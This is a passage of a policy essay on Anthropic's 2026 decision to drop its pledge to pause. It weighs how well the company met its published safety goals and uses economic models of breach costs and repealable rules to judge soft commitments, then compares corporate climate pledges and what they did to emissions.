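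They were persuaded partly by comparing the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept its pledge and paused, but it would have fallen behind. It could also have kept the pledge and used the escape clause that let it lower its protections if a rival reached the same threshold without equivalent ones. But that would have given it an incentive to argue that its own model added little to the danger, even if it added a lot. They thought it better to drop the pledge openly, explain why, and offer something in its place.

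Williams and Freund also liked what Anthropic offered. It now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. These assess the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explain why it decided to go ahead. They knew of no other leading company that did this in a structured way. The old policy left the protections for future models largely undefined, whereas the new Roadmap sets concrete goals with dates. Anthropic also kept its existing protections and promised to make a significant effort to match a rival's better ones where the costs are comparable.

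Williams and Freund still think that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, a release without adequate protections would have drawn scrutiny from the public and possibly regulators. They do not expect the same reaction to a report in which Anthropic admits that the risk is too high and goes ahead anyway. The change worried them less than it worried others because they had never thought a real pause likely. They would have liked Anthropic to promise a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or to require board approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability, since neither would have been much of a burden.

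Even a promise that a company eventually breaks can get work on protections started earlier. The view that Anthropic should not retain a promise it would not follow is reasonable, but the new goals and reports now have to prompt that early work instead.

Williams and Freund also feared that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding any transparency. That July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that even the leaders in safety practice were retreating from earlier commitments, naming Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This is consistent with what Williams and Freund feared, but it does not show that Anthropic's example led the others to retreat.

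### Checking the company's own grades

Most of what Karnofsky says about life inside Anthropic is testimony, and outsiders cannot confirm that a published goal, rather than ordinary management, got a team to cooperate. He worked for the company and had spent a year pushing for the rewrite, and a commenter under his post pointed out that he stood to gain from Anthropic's share sale through his marriage. His admission that staff felt pressure to find models safe deserves more trust than his praise of the old policy, because it embarrasses his employer. But his argument also depends on that admission, since the pressure is one of his main reasons for dropping the strict rule.

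He concedes that vaguer policies leave more room for motivated reasoning, but says this is a necessary tradeoff for being able to change course. Mowshowitz thinks the tradeoff is a bad one. Anthropic has promised to make a good argument before it goes ahead, he writes, and "They decide what is a good argument." The Roadmap has a similar weakness, because Anthropic (2026) says it will try to avoid making goals less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve them, but it also judges why it changed them.

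Still, outsiders can compare the goals with the results, because Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the original wording and dates.

| Goal set in February 2026 | Target date | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three unconventional security projects | April 1, 2026 | Started two by April 2, then moved a deadline for one of them from May 15 to September 30 |
| Write an internal report on how keeping customer data affects safety | April 1, 2026 | Finished on March 29, then decided not to set a follow-up goal |
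| Publish policy proposals for governments | July 1, 2026 | Met the goal by July 8 |
| Check Claude's training and behaviour against its published principles | October 1, 2026 | Did much of the work, then retired the goal on October 19 |
| Match outside experts at finding jailbreaks | January 1, 2027 | Finished on October 6 |

Anthropic was fairly open about where it fell short. On the goal about Claude's principles, it admitted that it had tested its safety arguments less extensively than it intended. It had also stopped routinely checking samples of training data, because the checks found nothing that its other reviews had missed. Stopping may have been sensible, but outsiders cannot verify that reason because they have not seen the data.

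The jailbreak result looks more reliable. Anthropic's automated system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, so lenient grading probably did not decide the outcome. But the original goal covered both chemical and biological weapons, and the comparison Anthropic describes covers only the biological filters.

Anthropic's decision about customer data bears more directly on Karnofsky's theory. The company was starting a major project to change how it keeps data, and it decided not to set a public deadline because it expected other internal processes to move the work along well enough. If so, some safety work gets done without a public goal, which makes it harder to know how much public goals add elsewhere.

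An outside review of the first Risk Report is a better test of how leniently Anthropic assesses itself. In that report, published with the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, counted a missing answer as a "no", and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests. Fear of a compulsory pause probably does not explain the weak support for the conclusion, since Anthropic was dropping its pledge to pause at the same time.

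In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. The company also disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, and it downgraded its February verdict.

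The August report fits Karnofsky's prediction that Anthropic would find it easier to be honest once an alarming conclusion no longer forced it to stop. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that he had been wrong to be sceptical of these reports, because Anthropic revealed alarming things that it did not have to disclose. He still expects companies to change a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and thinks they should be willing to make some real sacrifices before they do. By then the Long-Term Benefit Trust could ask for an outside review of the report, but it had not done so.

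## When the cost of breaking a promise is enough

Karnofsky thinks a company will work harder on safety if it would be embarrassed to fall short, but he doesn't say how much embarrassment it takes. Economists have studied that question for decades, mostly in the context of bonuses, supply deals and exchange rates, and a small model captures much of what they learned.

### A promise with a price

A company has promised not to ship a model without a certain safeguard. Shipping anyway would earn it g million dollars, where g is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 100. Shipping would also do $60 million of harm to other people. This can be an expected harm, such as a 1% chance of an accident that costs $6 billion. Breaking the promise would cost the company K million dollars, which is its breach cost. The company cares only about its own profit, so it ships if g is larger than K.

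The total value to everyone is g minus 60 when the company ships and zero when it doesn't. This leaves out K for now, on the assumption that somebody else gains whatever the company loses, as with a fine.

With no promise, the company always ships. The average gain is 50 and the harm is 60, so the average result is -10. Under an absolute ban it never ships, and the result is 0. If K is 60, it ships only when the gain is between 60 and 100, which is 40% of the time. Those releases earn 80 on average and do 60 of harm, for a net 20 on average, so the average result across all cases is 8. The soft promise beats the ban because it stops the releases that do more harm than good and allows the rest. It separates them perfectly because K equals the harm, so the company acts as though the harm were its own. Economists recommend pollution taxes for the same reason.

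At other breach costs, the average result is (100 − K)(K − 20)/200. This is zero at K = 20, where the soft promise does as well as the ban. The soft promise does better than the ban when K is between 20 and 100, and worse when K is below 20.

If K is 10, a ban would constrain the company more, but even this weak promise stops one release in ten. People who say that only commitments ranked above profit are effective often wrongly assume that a promise much worse than a ban doesn't constrain the company at all.

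That conclusion depends on some releases being worth very little. If every release earned at least 80, a breach cost of 60 would never stop one. California's maximum fine of $1 million alone would stop 1% of the releases in the model.

### Larger harms, and harms that grow with the gain

If the harm rises to 150, more than any release can earn, the ban is best because no release is worth it. But if a ban isn't available, the soft promise is still worth having, because a breach cost of 60 improves the average result to -28, from -100 with no promise.

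The accidents that frontier safety frameworks are meant to prevent could plausibly cause harms this large relative to the gain. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of $200 billion in damage, which is on the scale that OpenAI calls severe, is an expected harm of $200 million.

In the example so far, lucrative releases are no more dangerous than others. If danger rises with revenue, soft promises look worse. If the harm from each release is 1.2 times g, it still averages 60, and the result with no promise is still -10. A breach cost of 60 still stops 60% of releases, but these are the least lucrative ones and account for only 36% of the harm. The average harm from the releases that go ahead is 96.

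| Breach cost K | Releases stopped | Average result if harm is 60 | If harm is 150 | If harm is 1.2 × g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no promise) | 0% | -10 | -100 | -10 |
| 20 | 20% | 0 | -72 | -9.6 |
| 60 | 60% | +8 | -28 | -6.4 |
| 80 | 80% | +6 | -12 | -3.6 |
| 100 (same as a ban) | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The result depends on which promises a company breaks, as well as how many. Schaumburg and Tambalotti (2003), in *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy*, describe a central bank that makes the best plan it can and then abandons it with a fixed probability. A company that broke its promise at random 40% of the time would average -4, whether the harm was fixed at 60 or rose with the gain. The company with a breach cost of 60 also breaks its promise 40% of the time. It averages +8 when the harm is fixed, because it breaks its promise only when the gain is large. When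 the harm rises with the gain, it averages -6.4, which is worse than breaking promises at random.

A penalty that grew with the harm would fix this, but only if it grew nearly as fast as the harm. The company would never ship if staff, customers and governments always made it lose as much as the harm it did. A penalty of 80% of the harm would be 0.96 times g, slightly less than the gain, so the company would always ship.

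### A ban that the company can repeal

Suppose the company treats its rule as absolute and will not break it for any sum, but can repeal it at a cost of R. If it decides on repeal purely by money, it will repeal the rule and ship whenever g is larger than R. The outcome is the same as with a soft promise whose breach cost is R. A repeal cost of 60 gives +8, and a repeal cost of 10 gives -4.5. Treating the rule as absolute makes a difference only if the company also rules out repealing it for commercial reasons.

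If a company can either break a promise or repeal it, the breach cost K is the lower of the two costs. For example, if breaking the promise would cost 80 in scandal and repealing it first would cost 30, K is 30.

Repeal also lasts longer than a breach. Suppose a company expects three releases, each worth 40, and would lose 60 by either breaking its promise once or repealing it. Breaking the promise for a single release isn't worthwhile, but repealing it is, because repeal frees all three releases, which are worth 120 together. So treating the cost of repeal (R) as if it were the cost of a breach (K) makes a repealable rule look stronger than it is when the company has many releases ahead of it.

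Central banks are the best-known case of a repealable rule that people take seriously. In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed that governments solve their time inconsistency over inflation by handing monetary policy to an independent bank. As Rogoff (2021) recalls in *Risks to Central-Bank Independence*, referees objected that a government could take away that independence whenever convenient. He thought the difficulty of doing so might be enough to restrain governments. As late as 1992, 45 countries had inflation above 40%. Based on when inflation fell in each country, he argues that independence deserves most of the credit, though cheap Chinese imports and computers helped. Rogoff is defending his own idea, and countries may have made their banks independent after they had already decided to bring inflation down, but the barriers to removing independence probably had some effect.

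A government that wants to regain control of its central bank usually has to win a public vote in a legislature. An AI company needs only its own leaders' approval to change its safety policy, and the procedural part of R, the cost of breaking a promise, may be falling. Anthropic has revised its policy much more quickly since the February 2026 rewrite.

Rogoff doesn't want the barriers to be as high as possible, either. The economist Milton Friedman wanted to put a fixed growth rate for the money supply into the US constitution. Rogoff thinks this would have been a mistake, because changes in how people pay for things later made the rule unworkable. He also thinks central banks made the recession after 2008 deeper and longer by being slow to use an escape clause.

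In Susanne Lohmann's 1992 model, a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, and can dismiss the banker only at a cost. In ordinary times dismissal isn't worth the cost, so the banker can keep inflation low. After an extreme shock dismissal would be worth it, so the banker sets policy closer to what the government wants.

The same thing could happen inside an AI company without leaving much trace. Suppose overruling the Safety Advisory Group would do OpenAI 60 units of harm through resignations and bad press, and a release is worth 90. If the group expects to lose, it may approve the release with a few extra conditions. The leaders would then have no record of overruling the group, even though the safety rule had given way to profit. A group that preferred to be overruled in public would leave a clearer record, so a lack of overrulings is hard to interpret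 without knowing how the group's members think.

### Where the breach cost comes from

Fines are a simple way to penalise a broken promise, but most AI safety promises carry none, so companies that break them mainly stand to lose people's trust. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001) study informal agreements that no court can enforce in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*. A manager might promise a bonus for good work that both sides can recognise but neither could prove to a judge. The manager saves money by refusing to pay, but the worker will never rely on such a promise again.

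Let V be what trust is worth to the company in each period, after subtracting whatever the company gives up to keep that trust. Let d be the weight it puts on the next period, so that with d = 0.9 a dollar next period is worth 90 cents today. If the company breaks its promise now, it loses V in every later period. Today that loss is worth

V × d + V × d² + V × d³ + … = V × d/(1 − d).

The company keeps its promise as long as the gain from breaking it is no larger than V × d/(1 − d). With V = 5, the limit is 45 if d is 0.9 and 5 if d is 0.5. Baker and his co-authors use an interest rate r instead of d, and limit the temptation to 1/r times the extra value of the relationship. The two conditions are equivalent because 1/r equals d/(1 − d). A d of 0.9 corresponds to an interest rate of about 11%, and a d of 0.5 to one of 100%.

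Although no ordinary business discounts the future at 100% per period, d can still be low because it includes the chance that there will be a next period in which trust still matters. A company that thinks the contest to build advanced AI has a 50% chance of being over by then has a d of at most 0.5, however patient it is. If we use these limits as breach costs in the first model, the same trust gives an average result of +6.9 when d is 0.9 and -7.1 when d is 0.5. With V = 5, the soft promise beats the ban only if d is above 0.8.

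This is a serious problem for soft commitments. People who believe they are in a race that someone will soon win have less reason to protect their reputation, and the models they build near the end of that race may be the most dangerous. Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation is some evidence on the other side, because its investors were presumably counting on many years of profits, and a company with that future has a lot to lose by breaking trust. But its leaders may not share their investors' expectations.

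V also depends on what the company could fall back on if it lost trust. Baker and colleagues compare the value of a trusting relationship with the best arrangement the two sides could make after trust broke down. A good fallback makes promises harder to sustain, and can rule out an agreement that would have left both sides better off. An AI company's fallback is to keep selling to customers who no longer believe its safety claims. If no rival is more trustworthy, those customers have little reason to leave. The Future of Life Institute found that the leading companies had retreated from earlier commitments, and that retreat may have lowered V for all of them.

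The repeated-dealing formula also overstates the strength of promises that hold only some of the time. For Baker and colleagues, an informal agreement lasts only if it can survive the largest temptation that could arise, since people who foresee a breach will not rely on it. A breach cost of 45 stops only 45% of the releases in the model. If people therefore give the company only 45% as much trust, V falls from 5 to 2.25 and the breach cost falls to about 20. The promise now stops only 20% of releases, so people trust it even less, and this continues until the promise is worthless. With d = 0.9, V must be at least about 11 to avoid this spiral. The spiral could stop earlier if people value a promise that holds half the time more than half as much as one that always holds, and they may well do so. But simply assuming a value for K makes a half-reliable promise look more stable than it is.

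Outsiders usually can't see how expensive a safeguard would be for a particular release, so a company could ask for an exemption every time by claiming that its costs were unusually high. Levin (2003), in *Relational Incentive Contracts*, found that when one side's costs are hidden from the other, the best agreement that trust can support may require the same effort whatever those costs are, even though that is inefficient. By analogy, a crude rule that never changes may sometimes be the best a soft commitment can offer.

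The company also knows its breach cost better than anyone else does, and has reasons to mislead people about it. In *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (2012), only one side knows how well it would do if the relationship ended. If that side sets the terms, it wants to understate how well it would do, so that its promises strongly motivate the other side, and then to break those promises. An AI company would also benefit if researchers and legislators thought that breaking a promise would ruin it. Its statements about how much it has to lose are therefore poor evidence of K.

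### Who pays, and what people expect

Soft promises looked good because the total left out K, the cost of breaking them. *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (Obstfeld, 1991) studied governments that fix their exchange rate but can devalue in a crisis if they accept a political cost. Obstfeld argued that the penalty has to fall on the policymaker without hurting everyone else, as a salary cut would if the money went into the public budget.

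In the first model, a company with K = 60 breaks its promise 40% of the time. If the breach cost is pure waste, this wastes 24 on average and turns +8 into -16, which is worse than having no promise at all. The soft promise beats the ban only if less than a third of the breach cost is waste. When customers and staff move to a rival, the rival gains most of the value the company loses. But if a breach leads the public to stop believing honest safety claims from any company, nobody gains what is lost.

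Obstfeld also showed that the same penalty can lead to different outcomes, depending on what people expect. In one of his examples, a well-chosen political penalty leads the government to devalue in 13.5% of periods. The loss on his measure is 1.902, lower than the 2.162 under a permanently fixed rate. But if workers expect devaluation more often under the same penalty, they demand higher wages. Unemployment then rises while the rate stays fixed, which makes devaluation more tempting. The government devalues in 44.6% of periods, and the loss is 2.653. In another example, where the government had less to gain from surprising people, only the good outcome was possible.

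Customers could put similar pressure on an AI company. If they expect it to drop its filter requirement, they may design products that need the unfiltered model, and they will complain if the company doesn't release it. Their expectation that the company will break its promise then makes the promise harder to keep.

Companies also choose how strong to make their promises. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, argue that policymakers hold back from strong commitments because they would lose more by breaking them. In the first model, a promise with K = 60 loses the company an average of 42 per release: 18 in forgone sales and 24 in penalties. With K = 20 it loses 18, and under a ban it loses 50. If a weak promise earned as much goodwill as a strong one, the company would make the weak one, so outsiders who want stronger promises have to reward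 them more. The same incentive may partly explain why Stelling and colleagues found so many frameworks using "may consider" where a pause was at issue.

### What people feel they were promised

So far, K has reflected only the calculations of people who no longer expect to benefit from dealing with the company. People who feel cheated may also punish it when they have nothing to gain. Oliver Hart, who later signed the statement calling Anthropic unsafe, developed a theory of this with John Moore in *Contracts as Reference Points* (2008). They argue that a contract shapes what each side feels entitled to. If it allows several outcomes, each side feels entitled to the one it likes best, and whoever is disappointed does the job with less goodwill, which they call shading. An aggrieved wedding caterer might skimp on the cake's ingredients, or refuse to discuss last-minute worries, without breaking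 any term a court could enforce.

In Hart and Moore's model, the damage from shading, or holding back effort, is proportional to the disappointment. If employees get an outcome worth 10 less to them than the best one the contract allowed, and the proportion is one half, they hold back effort worth 5 to the company. A flexible contract lets people adapt when circumstances change, but gives them more to be disappointed about. Hart and Moore therefore expect contracts to be rigid on matters where the parties' interests conflict most, such as price, and flexible where they conflict less. A safety promise based on this principle would set a fixed rule on whether a safeguard must be in place before release, but let engineers choose how it works.

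The dispute over Anthropic's rewrite fits this account fairly well. Critics felt entitled to the pause, Anthropic felt entitled to revise the policy, and both could cite the same document in support.

In *Contracts as Reference Points* (2011), Fehr, Hart and Zehnder tested the theory on 328 students in Zurich, who traded over 15 rounds. Each buyer chose either a rigid or a flexible contract. In a rigid contract, an auction among sellers fixed the price. In a flexible one, the auction fixed only a minimum, and the buyer chose the final price later. The seller's costs then turned out to be either low, with a probability of 80%, or high. A rigid price never covered high costs, so the two sides could not trade when costs were high. Sellers who traded could deliver poor quality, which cost them 5 points and the buyer 40.

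Rigid contracts were more profitable for buyers than flexible ones. If all sellers were selfish, the opposite would be true, because selfish sellers would never pay 5 points to hurt a buyer. Buyers would then earn an average of 93 points with flexible contracts and 86 with rigid ones. But sellers often delivered poor quality under flexible contracts, even though buyers paid more, and almost never did so under rigid ones. When costs were low, the average price under flexible contracts was 51, compared with a minimum of about 40. Sellers also delivered poor quality less often when the experimenters lowered the maximum price, which left less room for disappointment.

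One result makes it risky to apply this to AI companies. When the experimenters set the terms at random instead of by competition, sellers punished buyers under rigid contracts too. In a companion paper, *Contracts, Reference Points, and Competition*, Fehr, Hart and Zehnder conclude that a contract becomes a reference point only if people agree on its terms in a competitive market. A company writes its safety policy alone, so the public may not accept even a strict one as fair. Researchers who considered safety policies when choosing between several employers are closer to the sellers in the auction. If strict wording prevents resentment at all, it probably does so more among staff than among the public.

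Research on individuals gives more direct evidence that people can bind themselves. In *Commitment Devices*, Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009) review studies of arrangements that people enter to help them carry out their own plans. They find growing evidence that people want such devices and that the devices can change behaviour. They call a device soft if breaking it has only psychological costs and hard if it has actual costs. By that definition, losing customers would be a hard penalty even if no outsider could block or punish the breach. The nonprofit IPA draws a similar line in a brief on savings accounts, where breaking a hard commitment brings a financial penalty and breaking a soft one mainly means letting down oneself or one's community.

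A company can't feel that it has let itself down, but its employees can, and Karnofsky's account of annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews relies on their feelings. The comparison is weaker in another respect, because someone who locks up savings usually wants the lock to work, while a company may make a promise for the praise and hope it never has to keep it.

### What the model leaves out

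In the first model, every dollar the company earns is treated as a benefit to society. If half of each gain is revenue taken from rivals, even the best possible release is worth only 50 to society and does 60 of harm, so a ban is best. The average result is then -35 with no promise and -8 with a breach cost of 60. Rivals may also respond to what the company does, but the model doesn't include those responses.

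It also treats the harm as known. Suppose the breach cost is 60 and nobody can tell whether the harm is 60 or 150. Choosing the soft promise over a ban gains 8 if the harm is 60 and loses 28 if it is 150. The ban is therefore better if the chance that the harm is 150 exceeds about 22%. This supports strict rules for the most dangerous capabilities, provided that somebody can enforce them.

The model's most important omission is that a real company can build the safeguard in advance, which strengthens the case for soft promises. In the model, the company can only ship without the safeguard or hold the release back. Suppose it can also build the safeguard for 20, before it knows how much the release will earn, and that the safeguard removes all the harm. Without a promise, it has no reason to spend the money. With a promise that costs 60 to break, not building the safeguard would cost it 42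 on average, so it builds the safeguard and ships safely every time. The average result is 50 minus 20, or +30, compared with +8 before. A ban would also achieve +30.

The result stays at +30 if the harm is 150 or rises with the gain, because the company compares the price of the safeguard with its own losses, not with the harm. Any breach cost above about 22.5 is enough to make the company build the safeguard. A breach cost of 20 is too low, because the promise would cost the company only 18, less than the safeguard. If the safeguard cost 45, the breach cost would have to be about 68, so K = 60 would no longer be enough. If the safeguard cost more than 50, even a ban would not persuade the company to build it, because holding back every model would be cheaper.

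## What happened to emissions after companies pledged to cut them

Climate pledges offer a test of whether promises get real companies to act early, as they do in the model. Thousands of companies have promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by some date, usually with no fine for failing, and emissions are measured every year. *Corporate net zero targets* (Dietz and Hastreiter, 2026) covers 1,972 large companies in high-emitting industries. The number with long-term net zero pledges rose from 70 in 2019 to 1,236 in 2024. A company reaches net zero when it removes or offsets as much greenhouse gas as it still emits, and most of the companies with pledges promised to do so by 2050.

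### Companies that were already cutting

Suppose a steelmaker pledges in 2020 to cut its emissions, and they fall from 100 units that year to 85 in 2025. Some of the fall would have happened anyway as old furnaces wore out. Researchers estimate how much using difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that adopted something with the change in a similar group that did not. If emissions at similar steelmakers without pledges fell from 100 to 92 over the same period, researchers would attribute 7 of the 15 units to the pledge.

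This estimate is correct only if emissions in both groups would have changed in the same way without any pledges. Suppose the first steelmaker had decided in 2018 to close its oldest plant, that the closure accounts for the 7-unit cut, and that its managers made the pledge because they knew the cut was coming. The pledge would have achieved nothing, but the method would still attribute the 7-unit cut to it.

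Companies seem to pledge when it is easy. In *Firm Commitments*, Bolton and Kacperczyk (2021) studied 17,385 listed companies between 2011 and 2019 and found that those with lower direct emissions were more likely to commit to a target. Dietz and Hastreiter found the same among high emitters, and also found that companies with better climate management than their industry peers were more likely to announce a net zero pledge the following year.

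Researchers disagree about whether companies that pledge are already cleaner than others. The final version of *Firm Commitments*, published in March 2026, reports that they tend to have lower emissions. Bauer, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *Corporate Green Pledges*, found the opposite in the United States, where large, high-emission companies pledged more often, even within the same industry. The answer affects how much pledges could achieve in total. It matters less when comparing companies that pledged with those that didn't, because researchers can match companies with similar emissions. Existing plans to cut emissions, such as by closing a plant, are a bigger problem for these comparisons because researchers usually can't see them.

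### What net zero pledges changed

Dietz and Hastreiter matched companies that made net zero pledges with companies that had not yet made one but had similar market value, emissions, region, industry and quality of climate management. Before matching, the pledging companies scored 1.84 on climate management and the others scored 1.21. After matching, the scores were 1.75 and 1.73. The matched sample contained 906 companies.

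Estimates of the change in emissions after a pledge were mostly negative, especially two to three years later. But the margin of error always included zero, so the data fit either a modest cut or none. Better measurements, such as emissions per tonne of steel, were available for about 200 of the largest emitters. These suggested a larger fall, but the sample was too small for matching, so the companies may have been like the steelmaker with the old plant.

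Dietz and Hastreiter found clearer changes in how companies planned. They scored companies on 13 management practices and gave more weight to the rarer ones, which are usually harder to adopt. These include testing a company's strategy against different climate scenarios and setting an internal carbon price, which means counting emissions as a cost when deciding what to build. Companies that pledged improved on this score relative to the others, although companies without pledges caught up on basic practices, such as publishing a climate policy.

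Some of the improvement came in the year before the pledge, mainly among companies that pledged in 2021. Planning may have convinced the board that net zero was feasible, and the board then used the pledge only to announce that conclusion. Or the board may have wanted to make a pledge and ordered the planning first, so that it could answer questions about it. In that case, the plan to pledge caused work that began before the pledge was public. Dietz and Hastreiter think pledges may formalise or lock in a direction that is already emerging, which is consistent with both explanations.

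This lends some support to Karnofsky's claim that published goals help organise work inside a company, and it doesn't rely on insiders' accounts. But a company can plan for years without cutting emissions. It may have good reasons to wait, such as doubts about whether governments will stick to their climate policies. Waiting still does harm, because warming depends on total emissions over time, and a company that reaches net zero in 2050 will have emitted more if it put off cuts for decades.

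### Studies that found larger cuts

Bauer and colleagues found a much bigger difference. They used a language model to search 44,605 news articles and announcements from 2005 to 2023 for new and specific commitments by US companies to cut emissions. Five years after a pledge, companies that had pledged emitted about 14% less than those that had not. But the researchers do not claim that the pledges caused the difference. They think investors learn from a pledge something that managers already know about the company's future emissions.

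In *The Impact of Carbon Targets on Firms' Carbon Performance*, Sun, Jia and Oliva (2025) compared 377 companies whose emissions targets had been approved by the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) with 377 similar companies without approved targets. SBTi is a nonprofit that checks whether companies' targets are consistent with international climate goals. After approval, emissions were about 10% lower than expected from the comparison group. When the researchers adjusted for changes in revenue, staff numbers, profit margin and environmental rating, the estimate fell to about 8.5% and was no longer statistically significant.

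The two estimates are close together, and the second is just too uncertain to rule out zero, so this is less of a reversal than it sounds. The environmental rating also depends partly on a company's emissions. If a target leads to cuts and the cuts raise the rating, adjusting for the rating removes part of the effect the researchers were looking for.

In their 2021 draft, Bolton and Kacperczyk compared each committed company with one of similar market value in the same industry. Direct emissions fell more at the committed companies in the first year, but the difference had disappeared after three years. The published abstract of *Firm Commitments* still says that companies reduce their emissions after committing, but that this has little effect on total corporate emissions.

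| Study | Pledges | Time after the pledge | Emissions counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietz and Hastreiter | Net zero, mostly by 2050 | About three years | Direct, purchased energy and suppliers | Probably lower, but possibly unchanged |
| Bauer and colleagues | New, specific pledges by US companies | Five years | Company carbon emissions | About 14% lower |
| Sun and colleagues | Targets approved by SBTi | Up to five years, mostly one or less | Direct and purchased energy | 8.5% to 10% lower, the smaller figure not significant |
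| Bolton and Kacperczyk, 2021 draft | Targets reported to SBTi or to CDP, a nonprofit that collects environmental data | One and three years | Direct | Lower after one year, no clear difference after three |

### Why the results differ

These researchers studied different kinds of promises. About 88% of the pledges in one of Bauer and colleagues' main samples involved investment in cleaner technology. A company that announces a new wind farm has often already decided to pay for it, so we should expect its emissions to fall, whereas a company that promises to reach net zero by 2050 may not yet have committed any money to doing so.

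The estimated effect of pledges also depends on the comparison companies. Dietz and Hastreiter matched pledging companies with others that had similar climate management, which removes some of the advantage that pledging companies had from the start. A comparison with less prepared companies would make pledges look more effective.

Time probably explains some of the gap too. It takes years to replace a furnace or a power station, and most companies in the net zero study had pledged only recently. Most of the approved targets that Sun and colleagues studied dated from 2020 and 2021, and their data ended in 2021, though they found that a few early adopters improved after four or five years. But this delay can't explain why the effect in Bolton and Kacperczyk's draft was there after one year and not after three. A quick fall that later disappears looks more like the result of well-timed pledges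 than of new investment.

Researchers must also choose which emissions to count. Direct emissions come from a company's own furnaces, vehicles and other equipment. Researchers often add the emissions from generating the electricity it buys, and sometimes those of its suppliers. A company can lower its reported electricity emissions without using less power, by buying certificates from a wind farm that would have run anyway. Suppliers' emissions are hard to measure, so data companies often estimate them, and errors in the estimates can hide a small cut.

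A company can also reduce its own emissions without reducing the world's. If it sells a coal plant, the emissions move to the buyer's accounts. Bauer and colleagues cite work by Berg and others that found companies often cut their reported emissions by selling polluting assets. A company's emissions per dollar of revenue also fall when prices rise, even if its total emissions don't. Between 2019 and 2023, companies in Dietz and Hastreiter's data reduced their emissions per dollar by about 25% on average but their total emissions by only about 7%.

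Good timing, certificates and asset sales all make pledges look more effective than they are, while noisy data and imitation make them look less effective. If pledges made better practices normal and rivals without pledges adopted them too, the comparison would miss that effect. Most of the estimates point towards lower emissions, so pledges are probably not only for show, but the 14% figure is better evidence that pledges predict cuts than that they cause them.

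A pledge can also change what a company does without helping the climate. In *Carbon Emissions and the Bank Lending Channel*, Kacperczyk and Peydró (2026) found that banks with climate commitments lent less to high-emission companies, which then borrowed and invested less and shrank. But these companies did not reduce their emissions afterwards. If this is right, the commitments constrained the banks but did not achieve their purpose. However, Sastry and others (2024), cited by Bauer and colleagues, found no reduction in credit to polluting industries after banks made net zero commitments.

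### When the 2020 targets came due

Net zero pledges for 2050 are decades from their deadline, but many older targets have expired. In *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, Lu, Kim and Jiang looked for the outcomes of targets that 1,041 companies had set for 2020. Of these companies, 633 met their targets and 88 missed them. The researchers could find no outcome for the other 320, or 31%.

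In 2017, Finnair said it would reduce its emissions intensity by about 17% between 2013 and 2020, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). In 2020, its financial statements did not mention that target. Finnair had instead set two new ones, for 2025 and 2045.

Only 12% of the companies that reported an outcome had missed their target, but the 320 that didn't report one had probably done worse. The researchers could check 117 of these, which had dropped targets for total emissions, and 63% of them would have failed. If the same was true of all 320, about 28% of the original 1,041 companies missed their targets.

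Missing a target had hardly any visible consequences. Lu and colleagues found news coverage of only three of the 88 failures. Of the 78 companies whose sustainability reports they located, only 16 plainly admitted the failure. They also found no significant effect on share prices, shareholder proposals, media sentiment or environmental scores. New targets, however, got plenty of coverage, and rating agencies viewed them favourably.

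ECGI's *When corporate climate promises don't match the numbers* (2025), an account of a lecture by Kacperczyk, mentions newer analysis suggesting that markets do punish companies for missing their targets. But if the penalty was as small as Lu and colleagues found, it is puzzling that most companies kept their promises.

One explanation is that many of the promises were easy to keep. Suppose a company emitted 100 units in 2015 and 80 in 2018, when it promised a 30% cut from the 2015 level. To reach 70, it only has to cut its current emissions by 12.5%. Bolton and Kacperczyk found that companies' emissions tended to be higher in the starting year they chose than in the years around it, particularly among high emitters. A company may have a legitimate reason to choose an early starting year, such as needing one with complete data, but the target then covers years that have already passed.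 Pfizer, for example, got a target approved in 2015 for the period from 2012 to 2020, so the target can't have caused what Pfizer did in the first three of those eight years.

The pandemic also reduced travel and production in 2020, which must have helped some companies with targets for total emissions. Others may have worked hard because managers expected a penalty that never came, or because staff cared about the goal. Lu and colleagues' figures do not separate these cases, so we can't assume that a promise constrained the company behind each of the 633 met targets.

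Companies whose targets are not yet due look less successful. *Decarbonization Commitments* (Kacperczyk, 2025) presents an analysis in which 72% of companies were cutting direct emissions more slowly than their pledges required, based on the past ten years. That figure is somewhat unfair to companies that pledged recently, because it includes years before their pledges, but 56% were still behind based on the past three years. When their deadlines arrive, some of these companies may do what Finnair did.

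### BP's retreat

BP weakened its targets seven years before they were due. In August 2020, when the pandemic had made oil cheap, it said that by 2030 it would cut its oil and gas production by 40% from 2019 levels, and the emissions from the oil and gas it produced by 35% to 40%. In February 2023, after a year of very high profits, it lowered the production target to a 25% cut and the emissions target to a cut of 20% to 30%. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had disrupted energy supplies, and BP's chief executive, Bernard Looney, said that governments and societies wanted companies like his to invest in the existing energy system as well as in the transition.

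In February 2025, his successor, Murray Auchincloss, gave up the planned production cut. BP now expected to produce 2.3 to 2.5 million barrels a day in 2030, compared with about 2.6 million in 2019. It would spend about $10 billion a year on oil and gas and cut its planned spending on cleaner businesses by over $5 billion a year. Auchincloss said BP had gone "too far, too fast" and that its optimism about a quick transition had been misplaced.

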